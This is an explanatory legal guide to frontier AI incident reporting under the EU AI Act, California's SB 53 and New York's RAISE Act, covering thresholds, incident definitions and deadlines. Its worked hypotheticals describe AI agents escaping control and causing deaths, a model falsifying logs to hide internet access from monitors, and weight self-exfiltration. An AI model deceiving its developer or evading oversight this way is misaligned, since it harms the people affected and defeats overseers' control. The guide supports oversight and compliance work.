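# Reporting serious frontier AI incidents under EU, California and New York law

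## The three laws and the companies they bind

Frontier AI incident reporting is the legal duty of companies that develop the most capable AI models to notify a public authority when one of those models is involved in a serious accident, an attack or a loss of control. The European Union introduced this duty in August 2025 and California in January 2026, and New York follows on 1 January 2027. The largest developers offer their models in all three places, so a company may have to report the same incident to three authorities by three different deadlines.

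Suppose that in February 2027 a model working as an agent (carrying out tasks on computers by itself) escapes its developer's control and shuts down part of a European power grid, and a patient on a home ventilator dies. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has two days to report the disruption to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. New York allows 72 hours for a report to an office within its Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). California allows 15 days for a report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), sets out these periods. They do not all start from the same moment, and the laws define the reportable event differently.

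### Why governments want the reports

New York's legislature gave its reasons for requiring incident reports in the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the act's final text, timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". They also let the government monitor the situation if a model develops capabilities that may threaten the public. This second reason is important because a developer often works with a model for months before anybody else can use it, and a failure inside the company may be the earliest sign of a dangerous capability. Without a duty to report, the government would depend on the company or a journalist to disclose the failure.

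Both state laws add a faster rule for emergencies so that somebody can act on the warning. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority able to respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists similar aims for a related EU duty: early detection, quick action, accountability and public trust.

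Another finding in the New York act is that incident reporting helps people understand the effects of AI after its release. Each developer knows little about its competitors' failures, but an office that receives reports from every developer can notice the same fault at two companies. California and New York will both publish anonymised yearly summaries for this purpose.

The legislature also explained why it made disclosure mandatory. It found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. The argument for a mandate is even stronger for incidents, because a company that is the only one to report its failures suffers embarrassment that its competitors avoid by staying silent.

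### The EU: a vague duty and a code that makes it precise

The EU's duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to track and document "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" and to report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

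That phrase sets no deadline, so a company that needs three weeks to find the cause of a failure could argue in good faith that three weeks was not undue. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to filing an initial report within two to 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, depending on the harm, and further reports until they have resolved it.

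The Code is a voluntary way to meet a mandatory duty. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "omnibus" that amended the AI Act this summer, notes in its recitals that codes of practice have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory that meets every deadline in the Code therefore has good evidence that it complied, but the Commission may still disagree.

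OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter; Meta has declined. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, it should explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Not signing frees the company from fixed reporting deadlines, but that freedom is probably worth little, because if it took 20 days to report a death, where signatories have ten, it would have to explain why the extra ten were not undue delay.

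The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an incident before then can involve a model still within its grace period.

### California: SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Much of it concerns publication, including a requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under a separate duty, every frontier developer, large or not, must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to Cal OES, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The term covers four kinds of event, only two of which require death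 or bodily injury.

The duty to report depends on the model as well as the company. A developer with one very large model and several small ones must report incidents only for the large one. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports for the others.

### New York: one act, two texts

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a law just after its enactment. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates her signature on that amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the December text, replaced it with a new article and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Commentary on the 2025 version is therefore an unreliable guide to the current law.

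Much of the replacement comes from California's law, including the thresholds and the four kinds of incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws point by point and finds identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. The 72-hour deadline is the main difference for incident reporting. New York's requirements may also expand, since the DFS office can make rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident.

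### Who must report

All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of its capability. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Under New York's text, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

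Revenue matters only under the California and New York laws. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore qualify because of its parent company's revenue.

| Developer | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | Must report; fines possible | No duty | No duty |
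| Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Must report; fines possible | Must report; no civil penalty | Must report; no civil penalty |
| Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | Must report; fines possible | Must report; civil penalties | Must report; civil penalties |

The EU column applies only if the model is on the Union market, and the New York column only if there is a link with the state. The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. This hardly limits the act for a public chatbot, because a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties for use, and some of them live in New York. But the act arguably does not cover an unreleased model that a Californian company trains and runs entirely outside New York. It would apply if a team in a Manhattan office helped to build the model.

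SB 53 contains no such clause, and Morrison Foerster conclude that it may apply to developers outside California. They also note that New York's law exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, while SB 53 does not.

For an incident during internal testing, it is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers the model than whether California's law does. Both state laws count a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a model above the threshold, so their duties can arise long before release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, nevertheless calls for a report where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", but a recital guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

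### What silence can cost

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The December text of New York's act had set those maximums at $10 million and $30 million. In both states the attorney general brings the case, and New York's act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

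New York's penalty clause applies to failing to report an incident and to other violations, such as making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaching the developer's own framework. A developer that has already committed one of these other violations and then fails to report an incident would therefore seem to face the higher maximum penalty for a "subsequent" violation. The act protects good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should reassure a company that has to describe an incident before it understands it.

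The two penalty clauses for failure to report apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that uses investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations has the same duty to report as its biggest competitor, but faces no civil penalty under either clause if it fails to do so. This gap is odd because a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a company with few customers can still lose control of its model.

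The EU's penalties can be far larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. A company that looked only at fines would put its effort into the European report, even though New York's deadline will often be tighter.

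### Article 55 is not Article 73

The AI Act's other duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, falls on different companies. It covers high-risk AI systems, whereas Article 55 covers general-purpose models. High-risk systems are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or safety components in regulated goods such as medical devices. If a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on another company's model and the tool causes a serious incident, the software company would report under Article 73, normally to a national market surveillance authority. The model's developer might separately have to report to the AI Office under Article 55.

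Sources differ on when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty as in force from that day. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

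The omnibus explains the disagreement. It postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to the two later dates, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also stresses that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it still formally applies from 2 August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to see which providers Article 73 could bind, so Latvijas Banka's dates seem to be the ones to plan around. Even then, systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

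None of this delays Article 55, which is in Chapter V. Under the omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will send its Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the Office must promptly pass the relevant information to that authority. Developers of some systems, including those in regulated products and those used in critical infrastructure, will still have to deal with a national authority directly.

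## Which events must be reported

California and New York require developers to report four kinds of event, which both laws call critical safety incidents. The EU requires them to report serious incidents, which the AI Act defines by the harm they lead to. These definitions only partly overlap. If a man takes his own life after a chatbot encouraged him, the developer probably has to report his death in the EU but not in either state. The two states, but not the EU, may require a report when a model hides its actions from its developer and no harm follows.

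### The four critical safety incidents

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, and the New York State Senate's text list the same four kinds of incident in the same words:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the modification or theft of those weights, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
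3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception is reportable before any harm has occurred.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so theft of the weights is one of the worst security failures a developer can suffer. Yet neither California nor New York requires a developer to report the theft until someone has died or been injured as a result, and the developer may never find out what the thief did with the model.

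SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property, even without an injury. This doesn't extend the duty to report. It only affects which employees are protected as whistleblowers, because the chapter protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

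A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
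- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as a loss of property. If a cyberattack costs a company $300 million in repairs and its market value drops by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold.

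The laws do not make clear whether harm must cross the threshold before the developer has to report it. Suppose a model helps terrorists make a nerve agent and their attack kills 12 people. On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, so the developer would not have to report the attack. On a broad reading, the risk was that such an attack might kill hundreds. That risk materialised when the attack happened, so the developer would have to report the 12 deaths that resulted. The narrow reading fits the word "catastrophic" better, but the broad reading fits the purpose of the laws, since a government would surely want to know about the attack. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, while New York's text has no such requirement.

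The theft of weights worth more than $1 billion is probably not a catastrophe in itself if the thief is human. Both laws count intangible property, but the definition requires the model to do something. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be evading its developer's control, but the developer would still have the original and probably would not have lost $1 billion worth of property.

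Neither state defines loss of control. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes the risk of it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is a sensible guide, although it has no legal force in America. One bodily injury is enough to meet the test for loss of control, and it need not be serious, but property damage does not count. If an agent escapes and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the incident does not meet this test. It also falls short of the catastrophic threshold, at least on the narrow reading.

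### When deception counts

Suppose a developer uses a model internally to write software, and the model falsifies its activity logs to hide from staff that it has gained internet access. Whether the developer must report this depends on several conditions.

The model must have used deception against the developer, so lying to a customer is not enough, however serious the lie. The deception must also be meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as with the false logs. A false claim to have finished a task is deceptive, but it usually leaves the monitoring intact. Neither law requires the deception to succeed, so a failed attempt seems to be enough.

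Developers routinely run tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without the exclusion for evaluations they would have to consider a report whenever the model did so. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It probably does not apply if a developer is testing how well a model can hack and the model conceals its actions from the people supervising the test.

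The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither law specifies the baseline for this increase. One possible baseline is the developer's most recent risk assessment. This would be perverse, because a developer that had already predicted frequent deception could argue that another example showed no increase. Another is the same model without the deceptive behaviour, but then almost any attempt to subvert monitoring would count and the condition would exclude little. A better test is probably whether the behaviour weakens a safeguard that the developer relies on to prevent one of the listed catastrophes. On that test, false logs that hide internet access are a strong candidate for a report, while a model that hides its use of a banned software library is not.

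### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, contains the definition of a serious incident. An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, must lead directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to somebody's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
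- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission published the draft for comment before finalising it. The draft is still useful by analogy because the reporting duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models depend on the same definition of a serious incident, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* recommends that companies subject to both duties align their reporting processes where possible.

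Under the draft, serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and serious psychological illness. The EU's threshold for physical harm is higher than that of the American laws, which count any bodily injury caused by loss of control. The EU definition also covers serious psychological illness, which "bodily injury" probably excludes.

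A disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported only if it is both serious and irreversible. Under the draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity. Irreversibility is much harder to show. The Commission's examples include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct, contaminated soil, and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace. If the provider does not know by the deadline whether the disruption is irreversible, under the draft it should still file an initial report.

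The Act's wording doesn't require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious. Read literally, it could make a single unlawful act of discrimination reportable. The Commission avoids this by limiting the duty to infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. This limit is sensible, but a court could reject the Commission's interpretation.

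For property, one factor in the draft is whether the damage prevents the property from serving its intended purpose. The damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That is a small sum for a cheap object, so it cannot sensibly be the whole test. Other factors include permanence, cultural significance and the effect on people's livelihoods. The draft has no equivalent of the $1 billion threshold in the American laws.

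### A definition for systems, applied to models

Article 3(49) covers incidents of an AI *system*, the finished product, but Article 55 places its duty on the provider of the *model* inside it. The same company often makes both, though thousands of other companies' products may also use the model.

Under the Code, a signatory must report if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to one of the listed harms, whoever built the product. The report must describe the chain of events and, eventually, the model outputs that contributed. This is a reasonable way to apply the definition to model providers, because Article 55 would otherwise require them to report incidents without a definition that fitted them.

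However, the Code's list of harms is longer than the one in Article 3(49) of the Act. It adds "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". A cyberattack that leads to a death or serious property damage is already a serious incident under the Act, so the two texts differ on breaches that lead to none of the Act's harms.

There is a good argument that such a breach is not reportable. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The cybersecurity category appears only in the measure on deadlines, so it may only shorten the deadline for incidents that are already serious under the Act. A breach that caused serious damage to property would then have a deadline of five days instead of 15.

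The wording of the measure supports the opposite reading. It lists the breach, alongside death and damage to infrastructure, as an outcome that the model's involvement might lead to, and it does not require further harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the Commission's reporting template, also presents the breach as a separate category. And the Code is voluntary, so companies could have agreed to report more than the Act requires.

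A signatory should probably report a serious breach under the Code, because it has promised to follow the Code and the measure's text covers such a breach. A company that has not signed has a stronger case for not reporting, since only the Act binds it. Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the incident reportable, whereas Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it was.

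### How strong the causal link must be

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the EU's reporting duty to harm that comes about through someone else's decision. Under the Commission's draft, an incident is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system's error still counts as a cause of the harm, even though the doctor also made a mistake.

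This test alone would be far too broad. If a murderer uses a chatbot to look up the train to his victim's town, the killing might not have happened in the same way without the chatbot. It would not have to be reported, because there must be an incident or malfunction, and a correct answer about trains is neither. The draft also limits causation to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a user's unexpected error does not count.

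A developer will find it difficult to use the second limit to exclude deliberate attacks. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk that their models will help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. A signatory that has already assessed the risk of such misuse can hardly call it unforeseeable.

Under the Code, it is enough for the developer to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model's involvement led to the harm. This matters most for deaths with several possible causes, where establishing the link with certainty may take years or be impossible.

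California and New York use "results in", "causing" and "resulting from" without defining them or adding "indirectly". An American court would probably also ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, then whether the link was too remote. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader, because the developer's work with the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. If a model gave terrorists essential help with a nerve agent attack, its developer would not be excused just because the terrorists were the main cause of the deaths.

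New York's act allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. This protects the developer in a dispute about blame but does not remove its duty to report. The Code also recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although, according to act legal, it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### Unreleased models and models that others have changed

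Developers must report all four types of incident under the California and New York laws whether or not the model has been released. Both states' reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its deployment. An incident can also be reportable if it happens while outside experts are evaluating a model, even though giving them the model for that purpose does not count as deploying it.

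The laws are less clear about a model still in training. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so if a model escapes after half that amount, a developer could argue that it was not yet a frontier model. The argument is weak because both laws also refer to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can be a frontier model before its training is complete.

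It is unclear whether incidents involving unreleased models must be reported in the EU, because the Act excludes research models, but other provisions favour reporting. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use (European Union, 2024). Signatories of the Code also commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. The Code treats different versions of a model as the same model for many purposes, so a company that has released a model cannot assume that an internal version without safeguards is exempt from the reporting duty.

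Other companies often adapt a model with further training, especially if its developer has published the weights. In California and New York, the adapting company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, and most will use far fewer. The original developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but neither law settles whether an altered copy on somebody else's computers is still one of its models. The deception category covers only deception of the frontier developer, so if the copy instead deceives the company that adapted and runs it, nobody has to report that under this category unless that company is itself a frontier developer.

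In the EU, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, with obligations limited to the modification. The original provider may still have to report if its own model indirectly led to the harm. The Code provides for this by requiring signatories to make it easier for companies that modify or build on their models to send them information about incidents. It is unclear how far the original provider's responsibility extends after a major modification. Its responsibility seems weakest if the modification removed a safeguard that would have prevented the harm, but even then the harm may have depended on the original model's abilities.

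### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss is not itself reportable in the EU, but a signatory may have to reassess its safety framework if the near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. A later report on a serious incident should also include data on any near misses that the signatory can reasonably assume are connected to it, so in practice signatories have to keep records of near misses.

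The American laws treat near misses inconsistently. Suppose a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and an engineer stops it. The developer may have to report deception if the model disguised the transfer as a routine backup, but does not have to report anything if the model did not hide it, even though the model came just as close to escaping. There is some reason for the distinction, because a model that hides its actions is harder to stop next time. But an open attempt is also a warning, and the state would learn of it only if the developer volunteered the information.

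### Harm in other countries

Neither California's definition nor New York's depends on where the harm occurs. New York's act does require a link between the model and the state. If a developer loses control of a model it offers to New Yorkers, and the model causes a death in Japan, the developer must report that death to the DFS office.

It is less clear whether the EU duty covers harm outside the Union. Article 3(49) does not require a death or damage to property to occur in the Union, but an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it breaches obligations under Union law. The Act's concept of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the Union market, which suggests that legislators were mainly concerned with effects in Europe. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a death in Japan. The AI Office could reply that the same model is on sale in Europe and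 may fail in the same way there, and that incident reports should warn of such failures.

### Eight events under both definitions

The table applies both definitions to invented events. Each example assumes that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and has a link to New York, that the developer has signed the Code, and that New York's act is in force. "Probably" and "uncertain" mark the answers that the texts do not settle.

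| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies a model's weights. There is no sign of any injury. | No. Weight theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. | Uncertain. The Code lists weight exfiltration as a cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition does not mention it. |
| A man takes his own life after a chatbot encouraged him for weeks. | Probably no. A death alone is not enough, and this does not look like a loss of control. | Probably yes. An indirect link to a death is enough, and the developer need only suspect it with reasonable likelihood. |
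| An agent escapes its developer's control and cuts off a region's electricity for six hours. The grid restarts undamaged and there are no injuries. | No. There was no bodily injury, and the losses were far below $1 billion. | Uncertain. The disruption was serious but not irreversible. The Code's cybersecurity category may apply if the agent hacked the grid. |
| A hiring tool built on the model rejects thousands of applicants in the EU because of their ethnicity. | No. Discrimination is not one of the listed harms. | Probably yes. This is a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights, but the bias may have come from the tool and not the model. |
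| An agent acting without human oversight hacks a European bank and steals $200 million. | Probably no. The loss is below $1 billion, although the broad reading of catastrophic risk could make it reportable. | Probably yes. The loss is serious harm to property, and the Code also covers cyberattacks. |
| An unreleased model falsifies its logs to hide its internet access from internal monitors. Staff discover this within a day. | Uncertain. The answer depends on whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. | Probably no. This is a near miss, unless the model's access amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. |
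| A model gives terrorists expert help with a nerve agent, and their attack kills 12 people in Germany. | Uncertain. The risk was catastrophic, but the number of deaths is below the threshold. | Yes. The model's help indirectly led to deaths. |
| An agent evades its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers in Japan. Two patients die. | Yes. Loss of control caused deaths, and their location is irrelevant. | Uncertain. The deaths fit the definition but happened outside the Union. |

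The suicide is probably the most common of these events in practice. Whether it must be reported under the California and New York laws depends on the meaning of "loss of control". The laws refer elsewhere to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which suggests something closer to escape. A bereaved family might argue that a developer had lost control of a chatbot that ignored instructions to direct suicidal users to help. But if every departure from instructions were a loss of control, nearly any malfunction that injured somebody would be reportable, and the word "control" would add very little. In the EU, the difficulty is evidence, because the developer may have the conversations but know nothing about the man's illness or his other troubles, and it may learn of his death only from a newspaper. The Code therefore requires signatories to review sources such as police reports,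 media reports and social media posts.

If the power cut had killed even one person, it would be reportable in California, New York and the EU, even though the grid recovered. If the agent had instead destroyed transformers that take years to replace, without injuring anyone, the event would clearly be reportable in the EU. It would still not be reportable in California or New York unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agent had also deceived its developer.

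## When each deadline starts and ends

A developer with a fixed deadline has between two and 15 days to report an event that meets one of these definitions. If lives are in danger, California and New York also give it 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond. The start of each period depends on what the developer knows about the event, not on when it happened, so a company that learns in March about a death in January is not yet late. California, New York and the Code of Practice each set a different standard for that knowledge.

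| Duty | The period starts when the developer | Length | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: report to Cal OES | discovers the incident | 15 days | Optional |
| New York: report to the DFS office | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | Optional |
| EU Code: report to the AI Office | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks, then a final report |
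| Both states: emergency notice | discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | None |

### California: discovery

SB 53, in the text on Counsel Stack, requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", so the period starts at discovery. A committee analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly loosely describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident".

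SB 53 does not define discovery, so it is unclear how much a developer must know before the 15-day period starts. Suppose its staff have good evidence on 1 March that an attacker used weights stolen from the company to sabotage a factory and injure a worker, but they confirm only on 11 March that the weights were the company's. The report is due on 16 March if a well-founded suspicion counts as discovery, or on 26 March if discovery requires confirmation.

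The ordinary meaning of "discover" gives some support to the later date, because someone who only suspects an incident has not yet discovered it. New York's law expressly mentions reasonable belief and California's does not, which also supports the later date. But this is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant, because New York's legislature wrote its text later. A developer should still count from the earlier date, since fifteen days is usually long enough to prepare a short first account, which the developer can amend afterwards.

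### New York: determination or reasonable belief

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour period upon either a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The reasonable-belief trigger depends on the facts the developer has, even if nobody there has drawn the obvious conclusion from them. Suppose a company's incident committee meets every Thursday afternoon. At 09:00 on Monday, engineers find strong evidence that an agent that escaped the company's control caused a patient's death. The report is due at 09:00 on Thursday, even though the committee won't meet until that afternoon.

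The "or" between the two triggers is a weak argument for letting a developer choose the later one. A developer will almost always have enough facts for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so if it could choose, it would wait for the determination. The reasonable-belief trigger would then matter only to a developer that never made one. Even that developer could miss the deadline and then bring itself back within it by making a determination a month later, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

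Two other descriptions of New York's rules could mislead a compliance team about when the 72 hours start. The governor's December 2025 memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions only 72 hours from a determination. The Department of Financial Services also has an older cybersecurity rule for the financial companies it supervises. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agencies, explains that the 72 hours under that rule start once the insurance agency determines that an incident occurred. A developer that copied a bank's procedure for the older rule could easily file late under the RAISE Act.

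Disagreement about the law probably does not delay the deadline either. If a model falsifies its logs, the engineers may know every relevant fact on the first day while the lawyers spend a week debating whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The test under the act is whether the facts support a reasonable belief, and a belief can be reasonable even if another lawyer could reasonably disagree. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to assess the trigger while they investigate and not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

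It is also unclear whether the New York act covers incidents that happen before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that learns on 30 December 2026 that its model caused a death that week has no duty to report it to New York that day. If the developer makes a formal determination on 4 January, that determination would fall under the act, and nothing in the reporting section limits the duty to incidents that happen after 1 January. The developer could object that this applies the law retroactively. But since the report is short and the penalty for not reporting can reach $1 million, it would do better to file by 7 January.

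### The Code: awareness of the model's involvement

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets four deadlines for the initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

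Each period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The measure does not specify which deadline applies if one incident causes several of these harms, but it states each deadline separately, so a signatory should meet the shortest.

These are outer limits. The measure implements a broader commitment to report "without undue delay", in the AI Office's wording. A signatory that has all the facts about a death on Monday and waits until Wednesday of the next week to report it meets the ten-day limit but may still have delayed unduly. The measure also allows an exception in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. Neither California's nor New York's reporting rules have a similar exception.

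The Code's wording, read literally, could make a report late before the developer had any reason to file it. Suppose a hospital tells a developer on 1 February that doctors used its model to plan the treatment of a patient who has died. At that point, everyone attributes the death to the patient's heart condition. On 15 February, the developer reviews the model's outputs and finds that the model recommended a lethal dose. The developer has known since 1 February that its model was involved in the treatment, so on the literal reading, the ten-day deadline passed on 11 February.

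On the better reading, the ten days start on 15 February. The Code requires at least a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the death, and before 15 February the developer had no reason to connect the two.

An incident can also get worse after the reporting period has started. If an injured person dies on the twelfth day, the developer may still be preparing its report under the 15-day limit. But the 10-day limit for a death will already have passed if it runs from when the developer first became aware of the incident. The Code does not cover this case. Counting from the day the developer learned of the death would be fair, but the developer can avoid the dispute by filing that day.

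New York's standard and the Code's are close, but the Code's may be slightly lower because a person can reasonably suspect something before believing it. The Code's deadline may therefore start before a developer has a duty to report in New York.

### Whose knowledge counts

Neither the state laws nor the Code specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so it would be risky to assume that the 72 hours start only when the general counsel hears of the incident. If a security engineer reads an alert at 03:00 on Saturday and understands that somebody has died because of the company's model, the period has probably started.

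An automated alert that nobody has opened is a harder case. The company's computers have recorded the facts, but it is doubtful that the company has learned them as New York's act means the word. The terms "aware" in the Code and "discovering" in California's law also suggest that a person must know.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer's published framework to cover how it identifies critical safety incidents. If that framework promises continuous monitoring, a developer that leaves alerts unread all weekend could still be penalized for breaching it, even if the 72-hour reporting period had not begun.

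National Law Review recommends that staff record when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. These records could decide a dispute over a late report. Without them, the developer would have to reconstruct events from emails and chat messages, and the attorney general might treat the earliest message that mentions the problem as the start of the deadline.

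### The 24-hour duty

California and New York word their emergency deadlines identically. Once a developer "discovers" that somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from a critical safety incident, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The Code has no equivalent, and its shortest deadline is two days.

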